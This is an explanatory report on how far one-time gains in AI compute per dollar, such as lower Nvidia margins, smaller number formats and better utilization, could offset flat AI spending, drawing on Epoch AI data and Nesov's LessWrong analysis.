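# One-time gains in AI compute per dollar and how far they could offset flat spending

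## Why does compute per dollar matter if spending stops rising?

Compute is the arithmetic that a computer carries out. Developers of artificial intelligence use enormous amounts of it to train a model, which means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Since 2010, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.4 times a year, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. Most of that growth came from bigger budgets, and better hardware supplied part of the rest. If budgets stopped growing, nearly all further growth would have to come from hardware, which improves far more slowly.

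Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP/s, the number of FLOP per second, measures speed. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, illustrates the difference with Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format. In one hour at that speed, it would perform about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 16,000 years at peak speed.

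Compute per dollar, or price-performance, is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The figure depends on which costs are counted. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a chip's FLOP/s by its price. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Both measures leave out the servers, networking, buildings, cooling and power that a working data center also needs. In Epoch AI's data on training costs, chips account for only about half of the total.

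### From dollars to training compute

Four quantities multiply to give the compute of a training run:

training compute = hardware spending × FLOP/s per dollar × utilization × training time

Spending is in dollars and training time in seconds, so the product is in FLOP. Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on useful arithmetic during the run. It is always well below one because chips wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs.

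Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a system with 100,000 H100s, like the leading training systems of 2024, at $4–5 billion including the rest of the data center, or about $45,000 for each 10^15 FLOP/s. The whole system runs at 10^20 FLOP/s, so at $4.5 billion each dollar buys about 22 billion FLOP/s. Training for three and a half months at 40% utilization uses between 3 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

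Because the terms multiply, their yearly growth factors do too. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and that training costs are growing 3.5x a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 leaves growth of about 1.43x a year from everything except spending. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) instead divides 5x growth in compute by 1.4x growth in hardware to get 3.57x growth in investment. The agreement between 3.5x and 3.57x is weaker support than it looks, because the second figure was calculated from the other two growth rates, not measured.

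Epoch AI counts only the part of a cluster's cost that falls within a run's training period, so a longer run counts as more expensive. The remaining 1.43x therefore includes better chips and better utilization but not longer training. Spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute when measured in logarithms, which is the fair way to divide up a product.

### What a plateau leaves

In a spending plateau, yearly spending on frontier AI compute stops rising in real terms, so the first term of the identity stays flat. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, and Epoch AI found that it grew by only about 1.1x a year, based on a small sample of 22 models.

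Training time has grown faster, by about 1.4x a year since 2020, but Epoch AI expects it to reach an economic limit of around nine months in 2027, give or take two years. For a fixed release date, starting earlier allows more training but commits the run to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor h each year, a run of L years yields effective compute proportional to L × h^(−L), which is greatest when L = 1/ln h. Epoch AI's median estimates are 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithms, so h is about 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. Slower progress would raise the limit, to about twelve months if algorithms improved only 2x a year. But a longer run also uses up more of the cluster's life, so it doesn't increase the compute per dollar of hardware.

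A developer could also move chips from other work into training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this might sustain 5x growth for another one or two years while the developer's total compute grew more slowly. After that, FLOP/s per dollar is the only term that can keep compounding.

Nesov worked out how slow that would be. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with a combined peak of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. For 2026, he expected a single site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the newer Blackwell chips, providing about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s. By his count, that is a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55x a year. The price was also rising by 2.35x a year. At that rate, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion and a 2030 system $770 billion. He thought the 2028 system was borderline plausible and the 2030 system was out of reach unless AI had crossed further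 capability thresholds by then.

If spending stops rising after the $140 billion system, the speed of training systems will have increased about 2,000-fold in six years, from 2022 to 2028. After that, speed grows only as fast as compute per dollar, which Nesov put at 1.4x a year for a complete data center. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years (ln 2,000 / ln 1.4), until around 2050.

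The drop is steeper with Epoch AI's current figures, because at 5x a year a 2,000-fold increase takes only 4.7 years. Most of the gap between 3.55x and 5x probably comes from training time, which Nesov held fixed. Multiplying his rate by the 1.4x yearly growth in the length of training runs gives almost exactly 5x, though the two estimates cover different years and models, so the match is partly luck.

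Nesov's dates for the plateau are less certain than his arithmetic. Spending was still rising in late 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* puts Amazon's capital expenditure at $77.3 billion for a single quarter, with $220 billion planned for 2026 and "meaningfully more" for 2027. In 2025, Nesov had assumed that the largest cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year. The figures are only roughly comparable, since capital expenditure pays for much more than one training system, but a plateau could well start later and at a higher level than he supposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats a plateau as a real possibility. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars with uncertain returns, and they may cut back sharply if the revenue fails to appear.

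The growth rate after the plateau is also open to dispute. One reader replying to Nesov started from chip supply rather than budgets, and guessed that chip output would grow 1.3x a year and efficiency 1.2x, or about 1.55x combined. Nesov found this roughly plausible and interpreted it as 1.1x from investment and 1.4x from price-performance. The second 2,000-fold increase would then arrive around 2045. But this assumes budgets still grow 10% a year, so it is more a milder scenario than a correction to the flat-spending one.

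Another reader argued in the opposite direction, saying that chip sales pay for the research that improves chips, so a plateau in sales might nearly halt hardware improvement. Nesov answered that semiconductor advances take many years to mature, so research funded in the 2020s could still be improving chips in the 2030s. He conceded that if price-performance did stall, the slowdown would be worse than the one he described. Because this hasn't been tested, 1.4x is better read as an extrapolation than as a floor.

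How much compute per dollar matters for AI capabilities depends on how closely those capabilities follow compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links the two using the "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation organization METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. In the paper's model, algorithms improve through experiments that require compute, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. The growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

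They tested one implication on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share a training method but differ in size. Time horizon and training compute rose together along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off at the top. They did not consider this decisive. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028 but does not stop, their model has agents reaching one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that AI systems do not speed up research on algorithms without more hardware. If they do, a plateau would matter much less.

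### Turning a one-time gain into years

A one-time gain multiplies compute per dollar once, while a lasting growth rate multiplies it by the same factor every year. If a supplier halves its prices and keeps them there, buyers get twice as much compute per dollar from then on, but compute per dollar grows no faster the following year than it did before the cut.

To express such a gain in years, let g be the ordinary yearly growth factor and F the size of the gain. After n years, ordinary progress has multiplied compute per dollar by g^n. Setting g^n equal to F and taking logarithms gives

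years of trend growth = ln F / ln g

In practice a gain arrives gradually. If it takes T years, ordinary progress contributes g^T over the same period and the total increase is g^T × F. The T-th root of that total is the average yearly factor:

temporary rate = g × F^(1/T)

If g is 1.37x a year, near the top of the usual range of 1.3x to 1.4x for hardware, a one-time doubling of compute per dollar equals ln 2 / ln 1.37, or about 2.2 years, of trend growth. Spread over four years, the doubling raises growth to 1.37 × 2^(1/4), or about 1.63x a year, and growth falls back to 1.37x in the fifth year. After a decade, compute per dollar is twice what the old trend would have given, compared with 5.7 times if the 1.63x rate had lasted all ten years.

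A doubling of compute per dollar matters far less while budgets are still rising than when they are flat. At growth of 5x a year, it equals about five months of growth (ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years).

| Size of gain | At 1.3x a year | At 1.37x a year | At 1.4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 3 months |
| 2x | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 2.1 years | 5 months |
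| 4x | 5.3 years | 4.4 years | 4.1 years | 10 months |
| 8x | 7.9 years | 6.6 years | 6.2 years | 16 months |

Separate gains multiply, so the years they are worth add up. At 1.37x growth per year, a doubling is worth 2.2 years and a further 1.5x gain is worth 1.3, for a total of 3.5 years. Losses subtract years in the same way. A 25% rise in the price of the whole system cuts compute per dollar to 0.8 of its former level, a loss of about 0.7 years.

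When a gain applies to only part of the cost of a data center, overall compute per dollar rises by less than the gain itself. If chips make up half the cost and their price halves, the total falls by a quarter, and compute per data-center dollar rises by a third instead of doubling. At a growth rate of 1.37x a year, that increase equals eleven months of growth, while a doubling would equal 2.2 years.

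The formulas also assume that g does not already include F. If it does, even partly, they count the same progress twice. Nesov was uneasy about the label "one-time" because he suspected that much of the long-run trend in hardware is a series of such gains, each of which looked exceptional when it came.

If spending stops rising, three one-time gains are the main candidates for speeding up compute growth. Nvidia sells its AI chips for far more than they cost to make, and a lower gross margin (the share of the price left after the direct cost of production) would let a fixed budget buy more of them. Chips also do more operations per second when each number takes up 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, so training in these smaller formats gets more arithmetic from the same hardware. Large training runs now leave half or more of the chips' peak speed unused, and higher utilization would recover some of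 it.

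## How fast does compute per dollar improve, and what does the trend already include?

Published estimates of growth in compute per dollar range from about 30% to 49% a year. At 30%, a dollar buys twice the computing speed after 2.6 years, and at 49% after 1.7 years. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of compute and price. Those definitions also determine how much a one-time gain can add, because the trend may already include some of it.

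Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most AI work. In 2022, Epoch AI gathered prices and speeds for 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), their FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of 33% a year. Among the 26 GPUs in the set that researchers commonly used for machine learning, growth was 40% a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that the faster growth came from laboratories moving to better GPUs over time, and it preferred the 33% figure.

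Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, found a similar rate for leading data center hardware, using a broader definition of price. For this estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of a DGX, an Nvidia server with eight GPUs, by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the server and its internal connections. Epoch AI then adjusted for inflation using a producer price index for the data industry.

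In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) listed 102 Nvidia data center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and found launch prices for 68. Speed per dollar grew 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16) and 31% a year in 32-bit (FP32).

The highest estimate of growth in compute per dollar is 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), from a 2026 Epoch AI analysis of chip sales.

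All four estimates cover only chips or servers. *Slowdown After 2028* provides the only comparison for a complete data center, and it is rough. Nesov put a system built from the GB200, a chip of Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, at about $55,000 per chip. Each chip delivers 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 10^15 FLOP/s costs $22,000, compared with $45,000 in his H100 system. The cost roughly halved in two years, so compute per dollar grew by about 42% a year, though this figure is based on two rounded prices.

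| Estimate | Growth per year | Chips and period | Number format | Price basis | Deflator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 33% | 470 GPU models, 2006–2021 | FP32 | GPU | None stated |
| Rahman, 2024 | About 30% | Leading data center GPUs | 16-bit and 32-bit, each held fixed | Eight-GPU server, divided by eight | Producer prices, data industry |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 41% | 68 Nvidia data center GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16, with FP32 for chips before 2016 | GPU at launch | None |
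| Epoch AI, 2026 | 49% | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | TPP (speed × bits) | Chip as bought | Consumer prices |
| Nesov, 2025 | 42% | H100 and GB200, two years apart | BF16 (16-bit) | Complete data center | None stated |

### Why the long-run estimates differ

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their 41% is higher than Epoch AI's 30%. The first is the choice of chips. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* dataset covers more than 180 accelerators, including types that few companies bought, and each counts as one data point.

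The other reason is tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI analyzed them separately from a GPU's general-purpose cores, while Del Sozzo and colleagues used whichever was faster, arguing that the two compete for the same space on the chip. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed per chip grew 36% a year, not counting additional gains from tensor cores and AI-specific number formats. With tensor cores included, Del Sozzo and colleagues got 62%.

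Pooling gives a better record of what buyers received. As a forecast it is weaker, because Nvidia could only introduce tensor cores once.

The 41% also includes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for older chips. At the end of their series, the B300 does 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in 16 bits and 1,125 trillion in 32. The switch therefore about doubled the measured speed, which adds about 4% a year over 18 years. Without it, the 41% would be closer to 35%.

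Adjusting for inflation, by contrast, raises the growth rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues used nominal prices, which rose partly because the dollar lost value. If inflation averaged 2.5% a year, the 35% becomes about 39% in real terms. Epoch AI's 2026 series shows an effect of the same size, with growth of 45% a year in nominal dollars and 49% in real dollars. The same dataset can also appear with different deflators. Our World in Data, for example, presents Epoch AI's data using launch prices and the consumer price index.

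With the number format held fixed and inflation removed, the long-run estimates lie between about 30% and 40% a year, so they are closer together than they look.

### How Epoch AI gets to 49%

The 2026 figure describes purchases, so a chip that sold in the millions counts for far more than one that hardly sold. Epoch AI starts with the speed of each of the 24 chips, using a measure called Total Processing Performance:

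TPP = peak operations per second × bits per number

US officials adopted TPP for chip export controls, where one threshold has to cover chips with different number formats. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16).

Epoch AI uses one representative purchase price per chip, except for the H100 and the closely related H200, whose price it lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay.

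For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides by what buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(TPP × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

The result is an average weighted by spending. In the first quarter of 2023, it was about 0.92 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. By the last quarter of 2025, it was 2.3 times. Two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and its successor the GB300, made up 79% of the $60 billion buyers spent that quarter. An exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters, in constant dollars, rises 49% a year.

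The quarterly figures don't look much like an exponential, though. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when about 70% of spending went to the H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled within a year as spending shifted to Blackwell.

### A faster trend or a one-time jump?

Epoch AI calculated its interval of 36% to 66% by resampling the 12 quarters. Resampling cannot show how typical those quarters were, and they contain only one full change of generation.

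Earlier chips suggest that Blackwell's gain in performance per dollar was large partly because its predecessor, the H100, was expensive. In early 2023, the H100 delivered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, which Nvidia had released in 2020. It was more than three times as fast but cost about two and a half times as much. The GB200 then delivered 91% more per dollar than the H100 did in the same quarter. From the A100 to the GB200, performance per dollar rose 2.7-fold in about four and a half years, or 25% a year. Using the A100's price in 2020 dollars would raise that rate slightly, but it would still be far below 49%.

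A longer comparison again gives 49% a year, which seems to favor the faster trend, but it includes the whole gain from tensor cores. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at 37 times the cost-effectiveness of the P100, which came out nine years earlier, in 2016, just before tensor cores. The comparison also includes a smaller gain from 4-bit arithmetic, which affects the recent figures too.

### What TPP counts and what it leaves out

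On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. TPP is the speed multiplied by the number of bits, so it stays the same. A developer who moves training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the same H100 gets up to twice as many operations per second, but Epoch AI's trend includes none of this gain.

The GB300 is an exception to this pattern because Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed by half over the GB200 but left its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds about the same. The table gives Nvidia's peak rates per GPU, in trillions of operations per second, and the resulting TPP.

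| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | TPP at 16 and 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | Not supported | 15,800 | – |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues note the same exception in the B300, a version of the chip for a different server design. The B300's 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed.

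When a chip supports several formats, the export rules use the highest TPP. Epoch AI appears to do the same. It puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which performed about 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of around 300. Two hundred times that is 60,000, which matches the GB300's 4-bit TPP. Using its 8-bit TPP would give a ratio of only about 130.

A fit to Epoch AI's published quarterly figures reproduces the 49%, but the same fit gives about 40% if the GB300's 4-bit speed counts as only twice its 8-bit speed. About nine percentage points of the recent growth therefore come from faster 4-bit arithmetic on a single chip. Developers who still train in 8 or 16 bits get none of that gain. They get slightly less compute per dollar from the GB300 than from the GB200, because it costs about 13% more by Epoch AI's figures and does no more 8-bit work,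 although the higher price also pays for more memory.

Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers makes a GB300 up to six times faster at its peak. The 49% trend already includes a factor of 1.5 of that gain, but not the remaining factor of 4. Adding the full sixfold gain to the trend would count the factor of 1.5 twice, an error of about 1.3 years at growth of 1.37x a year. For the GB200 and H100, the trend includes none of the gain from smaller formats.

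Estimates that mix number formats freely can have much bigger errors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has presented a 1,000-fold gain in AI performance per chip between 2016 and 2024, which Del Sozzo and colleagues convert to 138% a year. His figure compares 16-bit speed on the P100 with 4-bit speed on a Blackwell chip and assumes that half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The smaller format contributes a factor of four and the skipping a factor of two. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, before adjusting for the newer chip's higher price.

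The other baselines are simpler to use. Epoch AI's 2022 figure and Rahman's 30% hold the number format fixed, so the full gain from 8-bit or 4-bit training can be added to them. The 41% from Del Sozzo and colleagues already includes the gains from tensor cores and the move from 32-bit to 16-bit formats, but none from smaller formats. All of these estimates use peak speeds, so none includes gains from better utilization.

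Profit margins are harder to separate out because every estimate uses prices, which change with a supplier's margin as well as its technology. The 49% includes the effect of the H100's price cut from $30,000 to $26,000, whether that came from lower costs or a thinner margin. It also includes the effect of any shift in spending towards Google's and Amazon's chips, which Epoch AI counts at close to production cost.

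The safer baseline for adding one-time gains is 1.3x to 1.4x a year. Removing the 4-bit effect lowers the 49% figure to the top of that range, and the remaining gain still depends heavily on a single change of generation.

### Is the trend itself a series of one-time gains?

Nesov suspects that the long-run trend itself consists of one-time gains, which would be a more fundamental problem than double counting within a particular estimate. If he is right, someone in 2026 who counts lower margins and smaller number formats as additions to the trend may be counting gains that will produce the next decade's ordinary 1.4x.

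Much in the history of Nvidia's chips supports his view. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of the progress to 16-bit hardware, tensor cores and larger chips, including GPUs that join several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia has also cut back the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use, presumably to make room for AI formats, and it can free that space only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the measured rates will continue, because many of the improvements are short-term solutions that may soon yield less.

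A baseline growth rate can already include a one-time gain. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, one reader expected price-performance to grow 1.4x a year until 2045 if nobody builds human-level AI before then. The reader assumed that computing speed per unit of chip area grows 1.25x a year and that general manufacturing efficiency adds 5%, which together give 1.31x. The rest comes from a fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin gradually shrinks, which is worth about 7% a year over 20 years. Adding a gain from lower margins to this 1.4x baseline would count the same gain twice.

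Despite Nesov's objection, two gains can be separated from the past trend. A trend measured in a fixed number format excludes savings from moving to a smaller format, and a trend in peak speeds excludes changes in utilization. For these two gains, the objection applies only to the forecast. If the known gains turn out to be most of what is left, it would be a mistake to assume that unknown gains will keep the baseline at 1.4x and then add the known ones on top.

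The past rate has varied too much to settle how many unknown gains to expect. According to AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, the cheapest 32-bit computing had improved tenfold about every four years (78% a year) over the preceding quarter century, but only tenfold every 10 to 16 years (15% to 26% a year) between 2011 and 2017. Epoch AI's larger GPU dataset gave a faster rate for an overlapping period, so part of the slowdown may come from the choice of hardware. A baseline of 1.2x a year would still be consistent with history.

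### Would flat spending slow the trend?

A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* raised the other objection, that flat chip sales would leave chip research underfunded and nearly halt progress. The reader assumed that steady hardware gains require exponentially growing research budgets and researcher hours.

A simple model helps to judge how abrupt the slowdown would be. Suppose that compute per dollar depends on a power of all the research done so far. While research grows at a continuous rate r, so does the accumulated total, and the power is whatever makes compute per dollar grow 1.4x a year. If yearly research then stays level, the total no longer grows exponentially. After t years it is 1 + rt times its starting value, and compute per dollar has grown by

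(1 + rt)^(ln 1.4 / r)

With r at 0.2, an illustrative value, growth falls from 1.4x a year to about 1.18x after five years and 1.12x after ten. Compute per dollar rises about 6-fold over the decade instead of 29-fold, or about 10-fold if research had been growing only half as fast before the plateau. In this model, a flat research budget keeps producing improvements, but over 20 years they add up to far less than the steady trend would. The second 2,000-fold increase in training compute, which Nesov placed around 2050 at a steady 1.4x, would come many decades later.

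Besides pointing to the long delay between chip research and its results, Nesov replied that the price-performance trend seems to have survived even though growth in the number of transistors per chip has mostly stopped. He wrote that people have always found it hard to predict what would sustain the trend. He also saw no clear sign that extra spending had recently sped up progress, which makes it less obvious that flat spending would slow it. He added that improvements in the rest of the data center could continue even if chips stopped improving.

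The delay is his strongest point, because it could hold off the slowdown for much of the first decade of a plateau, but it helps less after that. His point about recent spending is hard to assess because, if chip research takes as long as he says, the effects of the current boom would not show up yet. Makers of phones and ordinary computers also need better transistors, so they could pay some of the cost, but they have less reason to pay for the designs, packaging and memory that are specific to AI chips. In a long plateau, the baseline is therefore more likely to start near 1.4x and then decline.

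When the trend in compute per dollar slows, a one-time gain equals more years of trend growth, although it provides no more compute than before. A doubling equals 2.2 years of growth at 1.37x a year, or 3.8 years at 1.2x.

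## How much cheaper would AI compute be if Nvidia earned a lower margin?

Nvidia sells its AI hardware for about four times what it costs to make. If it charged twice the cost, the same money would buy twice as many chips. But a data center also needs buildings, power equipment and other companies' parts, so a fixed data center budget would buy only about 20 to 30% more compute. That is less than one year of progress if compute per dollar grows 1.37x a year.

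### From margin to price

With a gross margin of m,

price = production cost / (1 − m)

A chip sells for four times its production cost at a 75% margin and twice its production cost at a 50% margin. If production cost stays the same, lowering the margin from m to m' multiplies the number of chips per dollar by (1 − m') / (1 − m).

A one-point cut in Nvidia's margin raises chips per dollar by more when the margin is high. A fall from 75% to 70% lets the same money buy 20% more chips, while a fall from 55% to 50% adds only 11%. A cut to 50% gives 1.7 times as many chips per dollar if Nvidia starts at 70%, twice as many if it starts at 75%, and 2.5 times as many if it starts at 80%.

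### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the production cost of one Blackwell-generation chip. The B200 combines two large processor dies (pieces of silicon) with 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and package beside the processor. The dies do all the arithmetic but account for less than 15% of the production cost.

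| Part of the cost | Estimate | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 192 GB at $14–17 per GB |
| Packaging | $1,100 | TSMC's packaging revenue, spread over chips shipped |
| Parts lost in failed packages | About $1,000 | 65–95% of packages work |
| Two processor dies | $900 | $17,000 per wafer, 40–70% of dies work |
| Everything else | About $500 (the remainder) | Circuit board, power delivery, assembly, testing |

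The cost of the dies is easy to check. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, cuts them from 12-inch silicon wafers, each with room for about 64 dies of 800 square millimeters. If 57% of the dies work, which is the average of the range Epoch AI uses, each good die costs about $460 and a pair costs about $920.

Packaging costs are harder to estimate because TSMC doesn't publish what it charges Nvidia. Epoch AI starts with TSMC's total revenue from advanced packaging and assigns 70 to 85% of it to CoWoS, the process that joins the B200's dies and memory. It then multiplies by Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity, which it estimates at 63 to 70%. Nvidia's share of the revenue could be higher than its share of the capacity because Blackwell packages are large and complicated, so Epoch AI multiplies by up to 1.3. It divides the result by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips, allowing for Blackwell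 Ultra, a version that costs more to package.

When a package fails its test, the dies and memory inside are lost. If 80% of packages work, Nvidia pays for $4,750 of dies and memory to get one working chip containing $3,800 worth. Epoch AI's range for this loss, $420 to $1,700 per working chip, corresponds to success rates of about 90% and 69%.

Epoch AI estimates the chip's cost by repeatedly drawing a random value for each uncertain input and adding up the total. gentic.news gives the resulting range as $5,700 to $7,300. At reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, a cost of $6,400 implies a gross margin of 79 to 84%. The selling price is at least as uncertain as the cost, and using the extremes of both widens the margin range to 76 to 86%. At a 50% margin, the chip would sell for $12,800.

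This calculation assumes that production cost stays fixed, but it could change, most likely because of memory prices. Across AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The B200's $2,900 of memory is only 45% of its production cost, but including memory lost in failed packages raises that share to about 57%. If memory makers raise their prices, Nvidia's margin can fall without its customers paying any less.

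### Why Nvidia's overall margin is lower

Nvidia's company-wide gross margin has been about 73%, compared with roughly 80% for the B200 alone. Epoch AI attributes the gap to Nvidia earning most of its Blackwell revenue from boards, servers and racks, which include other components that probably have lower margins. For example, if chips made up 70% of Nvidia's revenue and had an 80% margin, everything else would need a margin of about 57% for the average to be 73%.

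The $6,400 also excludes research, software and networking. Networking helps explain the gap because Nvidia sells it alongside the chips at its own margin. Research spending affects how low the margin could go, but it doesn't explain the gap, since gross margin excludes it for both the whole company and a single chip.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimate that Nvidia charges a fourfold markup, or a margin of about 75%, and say it earns its margin on the whole system, including the processors, switches, cables and connectors around the chips. That is hard to reconcile with much lower margins on everything except the chip. The disagreement has little effect for a data center, though, because the saving depends on the average margin on everything Nvidia supplies, and 73% and 75% are close. Applying the B200's 80% margin to everything would be a bigger mistake, since a cut to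 a 50% margin would then appear to give a 2.5x gain instead of a 2x gain.

Part of the fall may already have happened. SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that published *TPUv7*, earlier estimated the H100's gross margin at above 85%. A chip sells for 6.7 times its production cost at an 85% margin, and for five times at 80%. If both estimates are right, Blackwell buyers pay a quarter less per dollar of production cost than H100 buyers did. But the estimates come from different firms, and an error of a few points in either could remove much of the difference.

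### What the rest of the data center does to the gain

Let s be the share of a data center's cost that goes to Nvidia. If Nvidia's margin falls from m to m' and everything else costs the same, the new cost of the data center, as a fraction of the old one, is

relative cost = 1 − s × [1 − (1 − m) / (1 − m')]

The expression in square brackets is the fractional cut in Nvidia's prices. Dividing 1 by the relative cost gives the gain in compute per data center dollar.

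A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, citing SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at about $50 billion, including buildings and infrastructure. Computing equipment accounts for $34 billion of that, including $22 billion for Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's share of the total cost, s, is therefore 0.44. Cutting Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% would halve its prices, so a data center would cost 0.78 times as much and each dollar spent on it would buy 1.28 times as much compute. If Nvidia sold at cost, each dollar would buy 1.49 times as much.

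The $22 billion is second-hand, so another estimate is a useful check. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports an analysis by Stacy Rasgon of the broker Bernstein. He estimates that a gigawatt costs about $35 billion, well below Nvidia's figure of $50–60 billion. GPUs account for 39% of this, central processors 3% and networking 13%. Nvidia sells products in all three categories, so its share is between 39% and 55%. The dilution depends only on proportions, not on the totals, and 44% falls within Bernstein's range.

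The table starts from a 75% margin and compares the two values of s.

| New margin | Nvidia's prices, relative to now | Compute per dollar of Nvidia hardware | Compute per data center dollar, s = 0.39 | Compute per data center dollar, s = 0.44 | Years of growth at 1.37x (s = 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.63 | 1.6x | 1.17x | 1.20x | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.0x | 1.24x | 1.28x | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 2.8x | 1.33x | 1.39x | 1.1 |
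| 0% | 0.25 | 4.0x | 1.41x | 1.49x | 1.3 |

Even if Nvidia gave its hardware away, compute per data center dollar would rise only 1.8-fold at s = 0.44, because the other 56% of data center costs would remain.

Bernstein's calculation starts from a margin of 70% instead of 75%. If accelerators earned a margin of about 50%, as custom chips do, the same capital would buy nearly 19% more racks. The formula gives the same answer with s = 0.39. Accelerator prices fall by 40%, the total cost falls by about 16%, and the budget buys 1.19 times as much. The article also mentions a 19% saving in capital spending, which is a different quantity, because buying 19% more racks with the same budget means that each rack costs 16% less.

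These shares of construction cost understate Nvidia's share of the cost over time, because buildings last longer than chips. Patel and colleagues give the useful life of a GPU cluster as four to five years, while data center leases typically run for 15 years or more. Spreading the $34 billion of equipment over five years and the other $16 billion over fifteen raises Nvidia's share from 44% to 56%. Adding electricity, which Bernstein puts at $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt site, lowers it to 48%. With that share, a 50% margin would give 1.32x as much compute per dollar, and a zero margin 1.56x. This calculation is close to total cost of ownership but leaves out financing.

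This second way of counting suits a spending plateau better, because a company that has stopped expanding can put new chips into old buildings. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* describes a steady state in which one AI company spends $200 billion every two years on five gigawatts, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for the rest. Once power and cooling requirements stabilize, the company could replace only the hardware. Equipment would then take up more of each year's budget, so a lower margin on it would reduce total costs somewhat more.

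### Why published estimates run from 1.2x to 4x

The estimates in the discussion under Nesov's post are much larger than Bernstein's. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about Nvidia's share of the bill and how far its margin falls.

One commenter expected Nvidia's margins to "mostly" disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of data centers with Nvidia chips by 30 to 60%, depending on how much of that cost is GPUs. If a 75% margin disappeared entirely, costs would fall by 30% if Nvidia received 40% of the budget, which matches the recent figures. For a 60% cut, Nvidia would have to receive 80%, well above any figure in Bernstein's breakdown.

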